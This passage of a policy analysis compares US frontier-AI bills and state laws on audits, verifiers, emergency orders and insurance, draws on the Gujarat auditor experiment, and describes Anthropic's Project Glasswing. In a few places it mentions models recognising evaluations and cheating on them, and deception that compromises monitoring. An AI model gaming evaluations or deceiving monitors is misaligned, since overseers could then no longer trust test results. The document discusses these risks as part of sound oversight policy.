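| Large | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Published framework; annual compliance audit; registration |
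| Very large | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

The June draft set its threshold at $500 million in annual revenue, like the state laws, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The new test covers a company that earns $100 million a year while spending billions on training, which the Illinois law would not. But because a company must meet both the revenue and spending conditions, a laboratory that spent $8 billion and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier.

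The bill defines a critical safety incident more broadly than California's law does. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the bill's four triggers, including loss of control of a model, require no harm. Under the bill, a developer would therefore probably have had to report the July attack on Hugging Face, which a California official said fell below the threshold in SB 53.

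The FRONTIER Act's annual compliance audit closely resembles the one in Illinois, with two improvements. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company could not pass by following a nearly empty one. The Under Secretary would also receive the full version of anything a company published with redactions. However, the clauses on audit reports mention only redacted copies for officials, and Congress should settle which rule applies.

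### A verifier inside the largest companies

Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), the kind of private body whose use is voluntary under California's SB 813. The IVO would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, including models that the company uses only internally. It would report at least every six months and would have to disclose any important limit on what it could examine.

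The IVO would send each report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time. Anthropic could redact METR's November assessment before publication, but the bill would let a company redact only the public version. Federal officials could see the full report on request. If they or a participating state attorney general thought the public version left out too much, the Under Secretary would review the redactions within 30 days.

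The company would have 14 days to explain how it would correct any faults, and the IVO would then have seven days to give its opinion of the plan. If new evidence undermined an earlier finding, the IVO would have to send another report within a week.

An IVO could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be unacceptably dangerous, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the company had failed to fix it. SB 813 contains no comparable test of results. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, the group behind SB 813, praised the idea of competing verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. But if the outcome is a catastrophe, it may come too late to be useful for judging the verifier.

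Victims could almost never sue a careless IVO. The bill gives licensed IVOs immunity for catastrophic harm from the models they assess, unless someone can prove by clear and convincing evidence that wilful misconduct caused a death or serious injury. Some protection may be necessary to attract verifiers, since the damages from one disaster could far exceed what a firm could pay. But this immunity would leave losing their licence as the main penalty for poor work. Developers would not receive the immunity.

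### Emergency orders

An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. As with California's driverless taxis, the restriction could apply to only part of the service, such as particular uses or groups of customers.

The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. In a sufficiently urgent case, the order could come first. It would last at most 45 days. The company could request a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request.

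A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding on the facts at that time. A federal court could overturn a final order, but filing a lawsuit would not automatically suspend it.

Breaking an emergency order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and a person who did so wilfully could face ten years in prison. The maximum penalty for breaching the ordinary reporting, audit and verification duties is generally $1 million per violation per day.

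How often the Secretary could use this power depends on the bill's odd definition of an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of disaster, and an imminent one as a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending". Read literally, this covers a model that has posed the same small risk for a year, because that risk is present. A court might instead decide that "imminent" means the disaster itself must be near.

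Under the second reading, the government could do little about a model that was too risky but not about to cause a disaster. The bill contains no express duty to reach an acceptable level of risk and no specific fine for failing to do so. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, and those rules might fill the gap.

### One developer under both laws

A hypothetical developer had $4 billion in revenue last year and $7 billion over three years, and spent $15 billion on AI in those three years. Illinois law would require it to hire an auditor, and the FRONTIER Act would put it in the top federal tier. Its framework promises that an outside team will test each new model for 30 days. A rival is about to release a similar model, so the developer releases its own after 12 days of testing.

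The Illinois auditor should report this as a deviation, and the attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first violation. But if the model earns $2 million a day, releasing it 18 days early brings in $36 million.

The federal maximum would depend on how a court counted the days. If it counted only the 18 missing days of testing, the fine could reach $18 million, which is still less than the developer gained. If the developer finished the tests 60 days after the release and the court counted all 60, the maximum would be $60 million, enough to make the early release unprofitable.

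Suppose the developer keeps its promise, but the outside team uses tests that are too easy. The Illinois auditor and the federal compliance auditor could both correctly report that the developer followed its framework. Only the IVO would have to decide whether the model was safe enough.

### Whose benefits, and whose risks?

The IVO would apply a standard the bill calls "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer meets it if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

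Suppose the imagined developer's model would bring $20 billion in benefits over its life but might cause a disaster costing $400 billion. The model would pass if the chance of disaster were below 5 per cent. If the IVO estimated 2 per cent, the expected harm would be $8 billion, well below the benefits, and the model would pass.

The bill does not specify whose benefits count. Suppose $15 billion of the benefits go to the developer and its customers and $5 billion to outsiders, while outsiders bear $7.5 billion of the expected harm. Society gains a net $12 billion, but outsiders lose a net $2.5 billion. The model still passes, and nobody has to compensate the outsiders.

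The comparison also seems to include benefits of any size, but it includes a harm only if a single incident could reach the same threshold of casualties or damage as in SB 53. It might therefore exclude a million small frauds.

An even bigger weakness is that the standard compares an AI model's total benefits with its total expected harm, so the developer of a more useful model may leave more danger in place. Suppose a model meets the standard, but a $200 million safeguard would halve its risk and save $4 billion in expected harm. The efficiency conditions in Hart and colleagues' model would require the safeguard, but the bill would not. A stricter rule would require every precaution that prevents more harm than it costs.

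The standard is also very sensitive to the chance of disaster, which nobody can measure well. If another IVO put that chance at 6 per cent, the expected harm would be $24 billion and the same model would fail. METR's work at Anthropic showed that such evidence leaves much room for judgement, even with weeks of access.

Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the cost-benefit analysis would be done by companies with a strong incentive to release risky systems. This is only partly fair, because the IVO would give the government an independent opinion. But without an emergency order, the company would still decide whether to release the system.

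Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, defends the bill's flexibility. He argues that it works better to license organisations to judge whether a company's framework is adequate than to fix detailed technical standards in law, because both the models and the best precautions will change. This is a good argument for leaving the methods open, but it is less persuasive for leaving open how much danger outsiders should bear, which Congress could decide without any technical detail.

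### How sure can an auditor be?

An audit can also go wrong because the auditor saw too little. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes four assurance levels that describe how much confidence an audit deserves. A higher level does not mean the company is safer, since a thorough audit might establish that it is dangerous.

| Level | Typical access | What the auditor may still miss | Estimated cost |
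|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Several versions of a model and selected documents, for weeks or a few months | Gaps between policy and practice; undisclosed models | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Deeper access to key systems, internal safety records and staff across the company, for months | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Full access to models, training data and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring over several years | Deception that compromises the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
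| 4. Very high | Full access by several independent teams, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1 the auditor trusts most of what the company says. At level 2 the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the model being examined is the one customers use. Only level 4 is meant to catch a company that is determined to cheat.

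*Frontier AI Auditing* rated the best practice of the time as level 1. It recommended that level as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as the next goal for the most advanced developers. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible, but the paper suggested that level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if major investment began soon. Later that year, METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. Its work there went beyond level 1 in several ways, but it was studying the pace of AI research rather than the company's safety as a whole.

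That distinction matters because an auditor who assesses one system correctly can still be wrong about the company. The public chatbot may have strong safeguards while employees use a more capable model with fewer. A company may also loosen a filter the week after the audit. The FRONTIER Act addresses both problems by covering internal use and requiring continuing assessment. An annual audit in Illinois could easily miss a change made between audits.

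Neither measure specifies an assurance level. An Illinois auditor could comply with a fairly brief review of documents and a few interviews, or spend months repeating tests. The access that the FRONTIER Act would give an IVO looks more like level 2 or 3. But level 3 also requires someone other than the company to pay the auditor, and under the bill the company hires its own IVO.

The companies involved should be able to afford the audits, since even a $5 million assessment would take about 0.1 per cent of the hypothetical developer's annual revenue. Leaks are a more serious concern, because an auditor who works for several rivals could pass secrets between them. Secure rooms, monitored computers and confidentiality agreements reduce that risk, and both the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act allow companies to require such protections.

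### An office with a lot to do

The FRONTIER Act relies heavily on the new Under Secretary, who would have 180 days to write the rules on frameworks, verifiers and model changes. The June draft had given the work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an existing federal body, and authorised $100 million a year for it, according to LawAI. The July bill sets no comparable budget. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another essay on LessWrong, predicts an unprepared and underpowered office. Congress could fund the office separately, but until it does, its weakness is a serious objection to a scheme that requires the government to assess the verifiers.

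The same essay points out that the Under Secretary could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. Training methods become more efficient over time. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train today would take only 10²⁶ in two years, and its developer would then have no duties under the bill.

The bill would let any member of the public, including an employee, confidentially report a critical safety incident, although ARI also criticises it as having no channel for whistleblowers. It would not stop a company from firing an employee for making a report. The June draft protected employees from retaliation, as does the Illinois law.

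Consumer advocates have been more favourable. Public Knowledge, which wants binding rules for frontier models before and after release, considers the bill the strongest proposal yet, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"* from Lori Trahan's office.

### Should federal law replace the state laws?

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers about disclosure, outside audits or incident reports for catastrophic risk. Despite the word "new", the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office names the existing California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and enforce general laws. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which relies on unfair competition and nuisance law, could presumably continue.

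Obernolte and Trahan argue that the risks cross state lines and that people's protection shouldn't depend on where they live. Industry also prefers a single rule. The trade association TechNet called the June draft a constructive starting point and welcomed the new bill as part of the effort to build a federal framework. A national law could reach developers that have little to do with Illinois, and its daily fines would be much harder to ignore.

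But the burden of complying with several state laws is easy to exaggerate, because the three laws are so similar that DLA Piper sees an emerging national standard in them. If states had waited for Congress, none of the duties in these laws would exist yet. State senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois law, argues in the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* that safeguards should be in place before a preventable catastrophe happens.

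The most practical objection to the federal bill is that, as ARI notes, it would displace state laws immediately, while the market for verifiers would take years to develop. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, the state duties would end that day, but large developers would have until July 2028 to publish federal frameworks and hire compliance auditors. The Illinois audits due to start in January 2028 would never begin. If the first IVO received its licence in July 2028, the largest developers could wait until July 2029 to hire an IVO. Congress could close most of this gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement begins.

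The July bill would also displace state law permanently. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the June draft would have done so for only three years. That draft was broader, however, covering state rules on the development of any AI model. If federal enforcement of the July bill proved weak, states could not respond by requiring their own audits, although their attorneys general could sue under the federal act, which would partly make up for this.

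Illinois law already includes a less drastic solution. If a federal law requires equivalent incident reports and outside audits, the state can let a developer comply with that law instead. A developer that then breaks the federal rules also violates Illinois law. If California and New York did the same, companies could follow one set of rules, and the states could still act if federal officials did not.

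## Who chooses and pays the reviewer: the Gujarat audit experiment and the insurance proposal

Under the FRONTIER Act, each of the largest AI developers would choose and pay the verifier that judges its models. Developers in Illinois will choose their own auditors, and companies that join Connecticut's voluntary pilot would typically choose their own verifiers. In a 2026 AI Frontiers essay, *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the Institute for Law and AI objected to this kind of arrangement, arguing that a verifier who depends on developers' fees has a financial reason to be lenient. It would prefer to make developers buy liability insurance, so that whoever assesses the risk stands to lose money by misjudging it.

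The Illinois law and California's SB 813 both forbid fees that depend on the result. A developer therefore can't pay extra for a clean report, but it can still hire a different reviewer the next year. Fathom supports private verification, but its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* criticizes OpenAI's proposal because it would let developers retain their own auditor, with no government-licensed evaluators and no rules to protect auditors' financial independence. Even a licensed verifier would need clients, though, and under the bills so far those clients would choose the verifier.

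### What an honest report costs the auditor

Suppose an auditor finds a serious fault in a developer's model. Each of the auditor's clients is worth $6 million in future profit, and there is an even chance that a client will drop an auditor who reports such a fault. Honesty therefore costs the auditor $3 million on average. If the auditor leaves the fault out and the government discovers this, the auditor loses its licence and all its clients. Honesty pays when:

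*q* × *L* > *r* × *V*

Here *q* is the chance that the government finds out, *L* is the total value of the auditor's clients, *r* is the chance that the auditor loses the client by reporting honestly, and *V* is that client's value.

| Number of clients | Loss if the government finds out | Chance of discovery above which honesty pays |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $12 million | 25 per cent |
| 5 | $30 million | 10 per cent |
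| 10 | $60 million | 5 per cent |

An auditor with many clients has more to lose, so a smaller chance of discovery is enough to keep it honest. There are only a few frontier developers, so their auditors have few clients and belong near the top of the table. A reputation for strictness could also frighten off other clients. If the auditor with ten clients lost one of the other nine as well because of its honest report, honesty would cost it $9 million, and the chance of discovery would have to exceed 15 per cent to keep it honest.

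The auditor could pick an easier test and never find the fault, so it may not have to lie. That choice of test is much harder for a government to detect than a false statement.

### The experiment in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which auditors stopped depending on the firms they audited. The researchers worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit an environmental audit every year.

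Under the usual system, the plant hires and pays a private audit firm. The auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and report to the plant and the regulator. Nobody checked their work very much, although auditors need recertification every two years, may not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and can lose their certification for inaccurate reports. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost around 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

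The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers left 240 of them under the usual system and made four changes for the other 233:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that one.
- They paid auditors from a central pool. The flat fee of 45,000 rupees was enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
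- They sent staff from engineering colleges, unannounced, to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. Half of these visits took place within ten days of the audit.
- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants audited under the usual system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7 per cent of plants were over the legal limit for particulates, the fine matter in boiler smoke, but the checks found that 59 per cent were. The auditors had placed 73 per cent of plants just under the limit, while the checks found only 19 per cent there. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that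 a plant was within the limit.

The four changes reduced such false readings by about 80 per cent, to between 5 and 6 per cent of the total. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more violations where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore came from the rules, not from better auditors signing up.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the usual system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the usual system account for part of the difference. When the researchers limited the influence of the most extreme readings, the reduction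 shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the plants that cut their pollution were mainly the dirtiest ones, which started far above the limit. These plants were also the most likely to face severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in under 10 per cent of cases when a plant was over the limit by less than half, but in over 70 per cent when it was at more than ten times the limit. Accurate reports changed little at plants that expected only a warning letter. This pattern is good evidence for the prediction that disclosure changes conduct mainly where someone can act on it.

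### A package of four changes

The sample was too small to test the changes separately, so the researchers introduced them together and cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution at the plants under the new system jumped just as the bonuses began, which may mean the bonuses had an effect. But the bonuses started for everyone at once, so something else that changed at the same time might explain the jump.

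Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on each other. Without checks, an auditor could pocket a higher fee or hand some of it back to the plant. With checks but no random assignment, auditors would still have a reason to seek a reputation for leniency. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking the readings.

In the example of the AI auditor, assignment and central payment mean that the client can no longer drop the auditor, so the auditor loses almost nothing by reporting honestly. Even a small chance of discovery is then enough to keep it honest. If the client keeps the right to choose, the auditor's honesty depends almost entirely on repeat checks. A 20 per cent chance of a check would not keep the auditor with two clients honest, even if every check exposed the hidden fault. With five clients, the same chance would be enough only if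 a check exposed the fault more than half the time.

The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers acknowledge that the checkers might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors. They roughly estimate benefits of $7,300 per plant against costs of $1,300, but this depends on strong assumptions about the harm from pollution.

### Could AI audits work the same way?

The central pool would be the easiest part to copy. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund to finance outside assessments. But METR takes no fees from developers and still depends on them for access, so assessors paid from a fund would also need a legal right of access.

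Random assignment requires enough interchangeable auditors. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked at the plants in the first year. For frontier models, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says that few outside assessors exist. If only three teams could do the work and one of them specialised in biological weapons, drawing lots might send the wrong team. Auditors also need time to learn a developer's systems. For such cases, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. The length of the appointment matters less than whether the company can end it.

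Repeat checks are much harder to apply to AI. Two inspectors who sample the same waste pipe should get similar readings, but the chance that a model will help cause a catastrophe can't be measured that way, and two careful teams could honestly disagree about it. A bonus for matching the second team would then reward auditors for guessing that team's conclusion.

A second test may not measure the same behaviour as the first, because models are learning to recognise evaluations and cheat on them, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model before its release rather than the weeks they used to get, which leaves little time to repeat tests.

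Still, a lot of audit work consists of facts that a second team could check, such as whether the company ran the tests it promised, whether the transcripts support the score it reported, and whether the auditor examined the same model that customers use. A regulator could also give auditors a model that its developer had deliberately trained to misbehave, and see who noticed. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical scheme, in which the monitor's employer secretly changes something to see if the monitor reports it. This would test an auditor's skill and effort, though perhaps not its willingness to give a paying client bad news.

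### Rewarding regulators for vigilance

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) presents a mathematical model of a regulatory market. A government pays private regulators, and each regulator decides whether to invest in good detection methods. AI companies racing to launch a new product can always take precautions, never take them, or take them only when they see that their regulator is good. Skipping precautions makes a company faster but risks a disaster, and a regulator that catches the company slows it down.

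In the main version of the model, a good regulator catches unsafe conduct 60 per cent of the time and a poor one never does. Being good costs the regulator 1 unit of profit. The government has 1.2 units to spend per company and can offer them in two ways. A bounty pays the regulator only for catching unsafe conduct. A vigilant incentive pays the regulator every time, unless the government finds that it missed unsafe conduct. The regulator's profits are then:

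| What the companies do | Good regulator, bounty | Poor regulator, bounty | Good regulator, vigilant incentive | Poor regulator, vigilant incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never safe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a good regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row of the table shows why bounties fail. The government pays only when a regulator catches a company cutting corners, so a good regulator that deters every company from doing so earns nothing to cover its costs. It stops investing, and the companies go back to cutting corners. The vigilant incentive pays the good regulator for this deterrence, while the poor one forfeits its payment.

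The payment has to be large enough to cover what good detection costs. Bova and colleagues derive the condition:

*g* > (*r*ₗ − *r*ₕ) / (1 − *p*ₗ²)

Here *g* is the payment, *r*ₗ and *r*ₕ are the profits of a poor and a good regulator before that payment, and *p*ₗ is the chance that a poor regulator catches unsafe conduct. With the figures above, *g* must exceed 1. If a poor regulator could catch half of all unsafe conduct, it would keep its payment more often, and *g* would have to exceed 1.33.

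Even with the vigilant incentive, some regulators grow complacent, because a poor regulator earns more than a good one once companies are always safe, as the top row shows. A more generous payment would encourage more regulators to be good, but it would also slow projects whose benefits justify the risk. That drawback matters less when outsiders would bear much of the harm.

The Gujarat bonuses avoided the problem with bounties because they rewarded accurate readings from clean plants as well as dirty ones. The FRONTIER Act comes fairly close to a vigilant incentive, since a verifier could lose its licence for missing a danger but would be paid whether or not it found one. A reviewer who wins work by exposing dramatic failures has an incentive more like a bounty, and Bova and colleagues warn against reputation systems of that kind.

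Bova and colleagues' result depends on a government that can discover what the private regulator missed. Such a government might be tempted to do the inspections itself. In the model, direct regulation deters more unsafe conduct but also holds up many more projects that were worth the risk. Bova and colleagues leave out collusion between regulators and companies, which is the worst form of the hired-referee problem. They also assume 50 regulators and 50 AI companies, far more than there are at the frontier of AI.

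### Putting the insurer's money at risk

Like an auditor, an insurer depends on its clients for income, but it also has to pay when a client causes harm that the policy covers. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $500 million and overlooks a fault that adds 2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a claim for the full amount. The mistake costs the insurer an expected $10 million a year, even if nobody learns that it was careless. Insisting on a repair might upset the client, but if the expected cost of that is $3 million, the insurer is better off insisting.

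The insurer's incentive to speak up depends on the size of the policy. If the policy covered only $50 million, the mistake would cost $1 million a year, and an insurer that cared only about profit would keep quiet.

Insurers can make clients more careful by charging more for higher risk, leaving clients to pay the first part of any loss, inspecting them, requiring particular safeguards or refusing to cover them. They can also pay for research that no single client would fund. An insurer that bore the losses of all four companies in the earlier example would save $12 million by developing the $10 million test that none of them would buy alone.

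However, insurance also gives the client a reason to be less careful, because somebody else will pay for the damage. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, asks when an insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh it. (Cristian Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance.)

Insurance can improve a company's precautions only if they were too weak. Trout thinks this is true of frontier developers because they face competition, have limited assets and tend to have optimistic founders. Insurance could help most with catastrophes that harm outsiders. Whether it does depends on the kind of risk, the kind of insurer and how insurers compete. An insurer fighting for market share may charge too little and ask few questions.

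The historical record is mixed. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, points to nuclear power, where insurers inspect plants and rate their safety. In the 1970s, insurers expected a serious incident about once in every 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be roughly right. The latest government report at the time had estimated once in every 20,000 years.

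Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent, and probably a closer one. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in a 2025 study that it had largely failed to make companies more secure. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, enforced their security requirements inconsistently, and routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which may have helped finance more attacks. Trout replies that cyber insurers have recently improved, for example by scanning their clients' systems continuously instead of relying on an annual questionnaire.

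### What a law on compulsory insurance would have to settle

Yoshua Bengio has called for governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators must, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report by the think tank CSIS. Requiring insurance would not achieve much by itself, because the details of the requirement determine whether the insurer has a reason to care about people outside the company.

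The law would have to define the harms covered. Trout recommends a narrow mandate for catastrophic risks, because customers and ordinary lawsuits already give companies some reason to prevent routine failures. The law would also have to set a minimum amount of cover, high enough to give insurers a reason to inspect carefully.

The insurance mandate would have to specify who may sell the policy. Large companies often insure themselves through a captive, a subsidiary that covers only its parent. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly looked into this. Trout would not let a captive satisfy the mandate, because it puts no outsider's money at risk and is unlikely to defy its owner.

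Trout prefers a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its policyholders. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a related idea, in which developers would share liability for each other's catastrophes. They might then set up a mutual, as many large American law firms have done, and monitor one another. This could help where safety depends on the least careful company. But a mutual would belong to the companies it was supposed to police, and they would have no financial reason to prevent harm that the policy did not cover.

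Finally, the law would have to settle when a developer is liable, because liability insurance pays only what the client legally owes. If victims cannot prove negligence, the insurer has nothing to pay and little reason to prevent the harm. It may save more by paying for lawyers than for safeguards. Trout reports that after some cyberattacks, insurers supplied lawyers who kept outside investigators from sharing their findings with the victim company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Trout therefore favours liability without proof of fault for certain catastrophes. Dean Ball, by contrast, proposes protecting certified developers from most claims over misuse.

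### Losses that insurers cannot price or pay

Insurers set prices from past losses, and AI's loss record is short and erratic. CSIS lists losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, over a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. In 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, applied a standard nine-part test of insurability to generative AI. Generative AI failed three parts outright, including the limit on the largest possible loss and the requirement that insurers know enough about what their clients are doing.

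Insurers would also find these risks harder to pool if many clients used the same AI model. If an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of a $10 million claim, and the claims are independent, it can expect to pay about $100 million a year and will very rarely pay more than $200 million. If all 1,000 clients use the same model and one defect causes all the claims at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average is the same, but the insurer needs enough capital to survive the $10 billion year.

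Many insurers have responded by withdrawing. In April 2026 the news site The Information reported that American state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Some insurers may never use these exclusions, and AIG says it has no current plans to. Specialist firms sell AI cover, but usually for no more than $25 million to $50 million per client. OpenAI had reportedly secured up to $300 million by October 2025, far less than the claims it faced.

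A law requiring billions of dollars of cover might therefore be impossible to obey at present. Governments faced the same problem with nuclear power and terrorism, and agreed to bear part of the largest losses. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory scheme in which developers would pay the government for this protection according to the risk they create. The nuclear model needs some adapting because, as CSIS points out, the United States has about a hundred commercial reactors, all at known sites and under one regulator, while a single AI defect could cause losses at thousands of unrelated businesses. No scheme of this kind works for a disaster that threatens humanity's survival, since the government could not pay either.

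Investors could supply some of the capital instead. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn regular payments from the developer but can lose their money if a defined disaster occurs. The buyers' money goes into a separate account at the start, so it would be available even if the developer went bankrupt. A regulator could require developers to issue a minimum amount of these bonds as a condition of a licence. Investors would still have to judge the risk, and the bond would have to define the disaster precisely enough for everyone to agree that it had happened.

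Insurers and investors would both need outside reviewers. Andrew Freedman and Gillian Hadfield argue in Fortune (2026) that an insurance market for frontier AI is hard to create today because insurers have no trusted outside assessment of catastrophic risk. Compulsory insurance would therefore do more to change who hires the reviewer than to reduce the need for one. An insurer that chose its own reviewer would want to learn about any problems before it set the price. If the developer hired the reviewer and forwarded the report, the insurer would face the same problem as the regulator in Gujarat.

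### Who would sell the policies

Much of the case for AI insurance comes from people who would profit from it. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), offers cover of up to $50 million per client. Trout discloses the employment and says that AIUC did not pay for the main research, which was finished before the job began. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, which Trout wrote for a wider audience with two of AIUC's founders, Dattani and Kvist, argues that insurers profit from measuring risk accurately. It also mentions that AIUC is developing the standards and audits insurers would need.

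The company also has ties to organisations that review AI developers or campaign for such reviews. Rajiv Dattani sits on the board of METR, where he used to be chief operating officer. Rune Kvist is on the board of the Center for AI Safety and once worked for Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), AIUC has given money to AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent audits.

These interests don't make the argument wrong, and anyone can check its reasoning about incentives. Trout also agrees with Schwarcz and Wolff that insurers will not make AI safer without help from public policy. But the prediction that insurers will learn to price AI catastrophes well is much harder to check, and AIUC's business depends on customers believing it.

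## Project Glasswing: a private company decides who gets protective AI

Most of the AI services described so far can harm outsiders, but Project Glasswing is meant to protect them by finding and fixing flaws in software that much of the world relies on. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company kept the model from the public and gave access to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything comparable.

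That choice affected people outside the company. A general release might have helped criminals, but the limited release left many organisations without the best protection available.

### Whom Anthropic chose, and who paid

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners. They are the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom and NVIDIA, the network and security firms Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not list them.

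In June, Anthropic added about 150 more members, based in over 15 countries, from industries such as power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining. The announcement does not name the new members or explain how Anthropic chose between candidates.

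Choosing by the number of people affected favours large suppliers, which is sensible. A hospital with 200,000 patients would not qualify, but it would benefit if its software supplier did. However, Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services. Anyone would probably choose these three because so many people use their software, but outsiders can't tell whether business ties affected decisions about less obvious candidates.

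Anthropic paid most of the initial cost, promising up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donating $4 million to open-source security organisations. (Open-source software is code that anyone may read, use and change.) After the credits, participants would pay $25 for every million tokens they sent to the model and $125 for every million it produced, so the project also introduced them to an expensive product.

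Governments had an advisory role. Anthropic discussed the model with US officials around the launch and worked with the US government before the June expansion. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model and reported a step up over earlier models in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reports that officials in several countries met banks to assess the danger, and that by early May the White House was considering rules on how companies release new models after safety testing. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that other governments were asking for access to such models.

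### From a finding to a public report

Partners search and repair their own software. Anthropic separately searches open-source projects and reports what it finds to their maintainers, the people who look after the code, often as volunteers.

The model first produces a candidate flaw, which may not be real. Anthropic normally passes it to one of the six outside security firms it has engaged, which tries to reproduce the problem, judges its severity and writes a report for the maintainer. Some maintainers ask for the raw findings instead, and Anthropic sends those without the outside check. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic suggests a fix where it can and tries to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it a large batch of findings.

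Since May, Anthropic has also kept a public ledger of the open-source flaws it has reported or plans to report. A new entry contains only a date and a hash, a string of characters computed from the finding's details. An attacker can learn nothing useful from the hash. Changing the details later would change the hash, so readers can eventually check that Anthropic did not rewrite them. Anthropic adds the status and severity once it has told the maintainer, and names the project and the type of flaw only when the flaw's confidentiality period ends.

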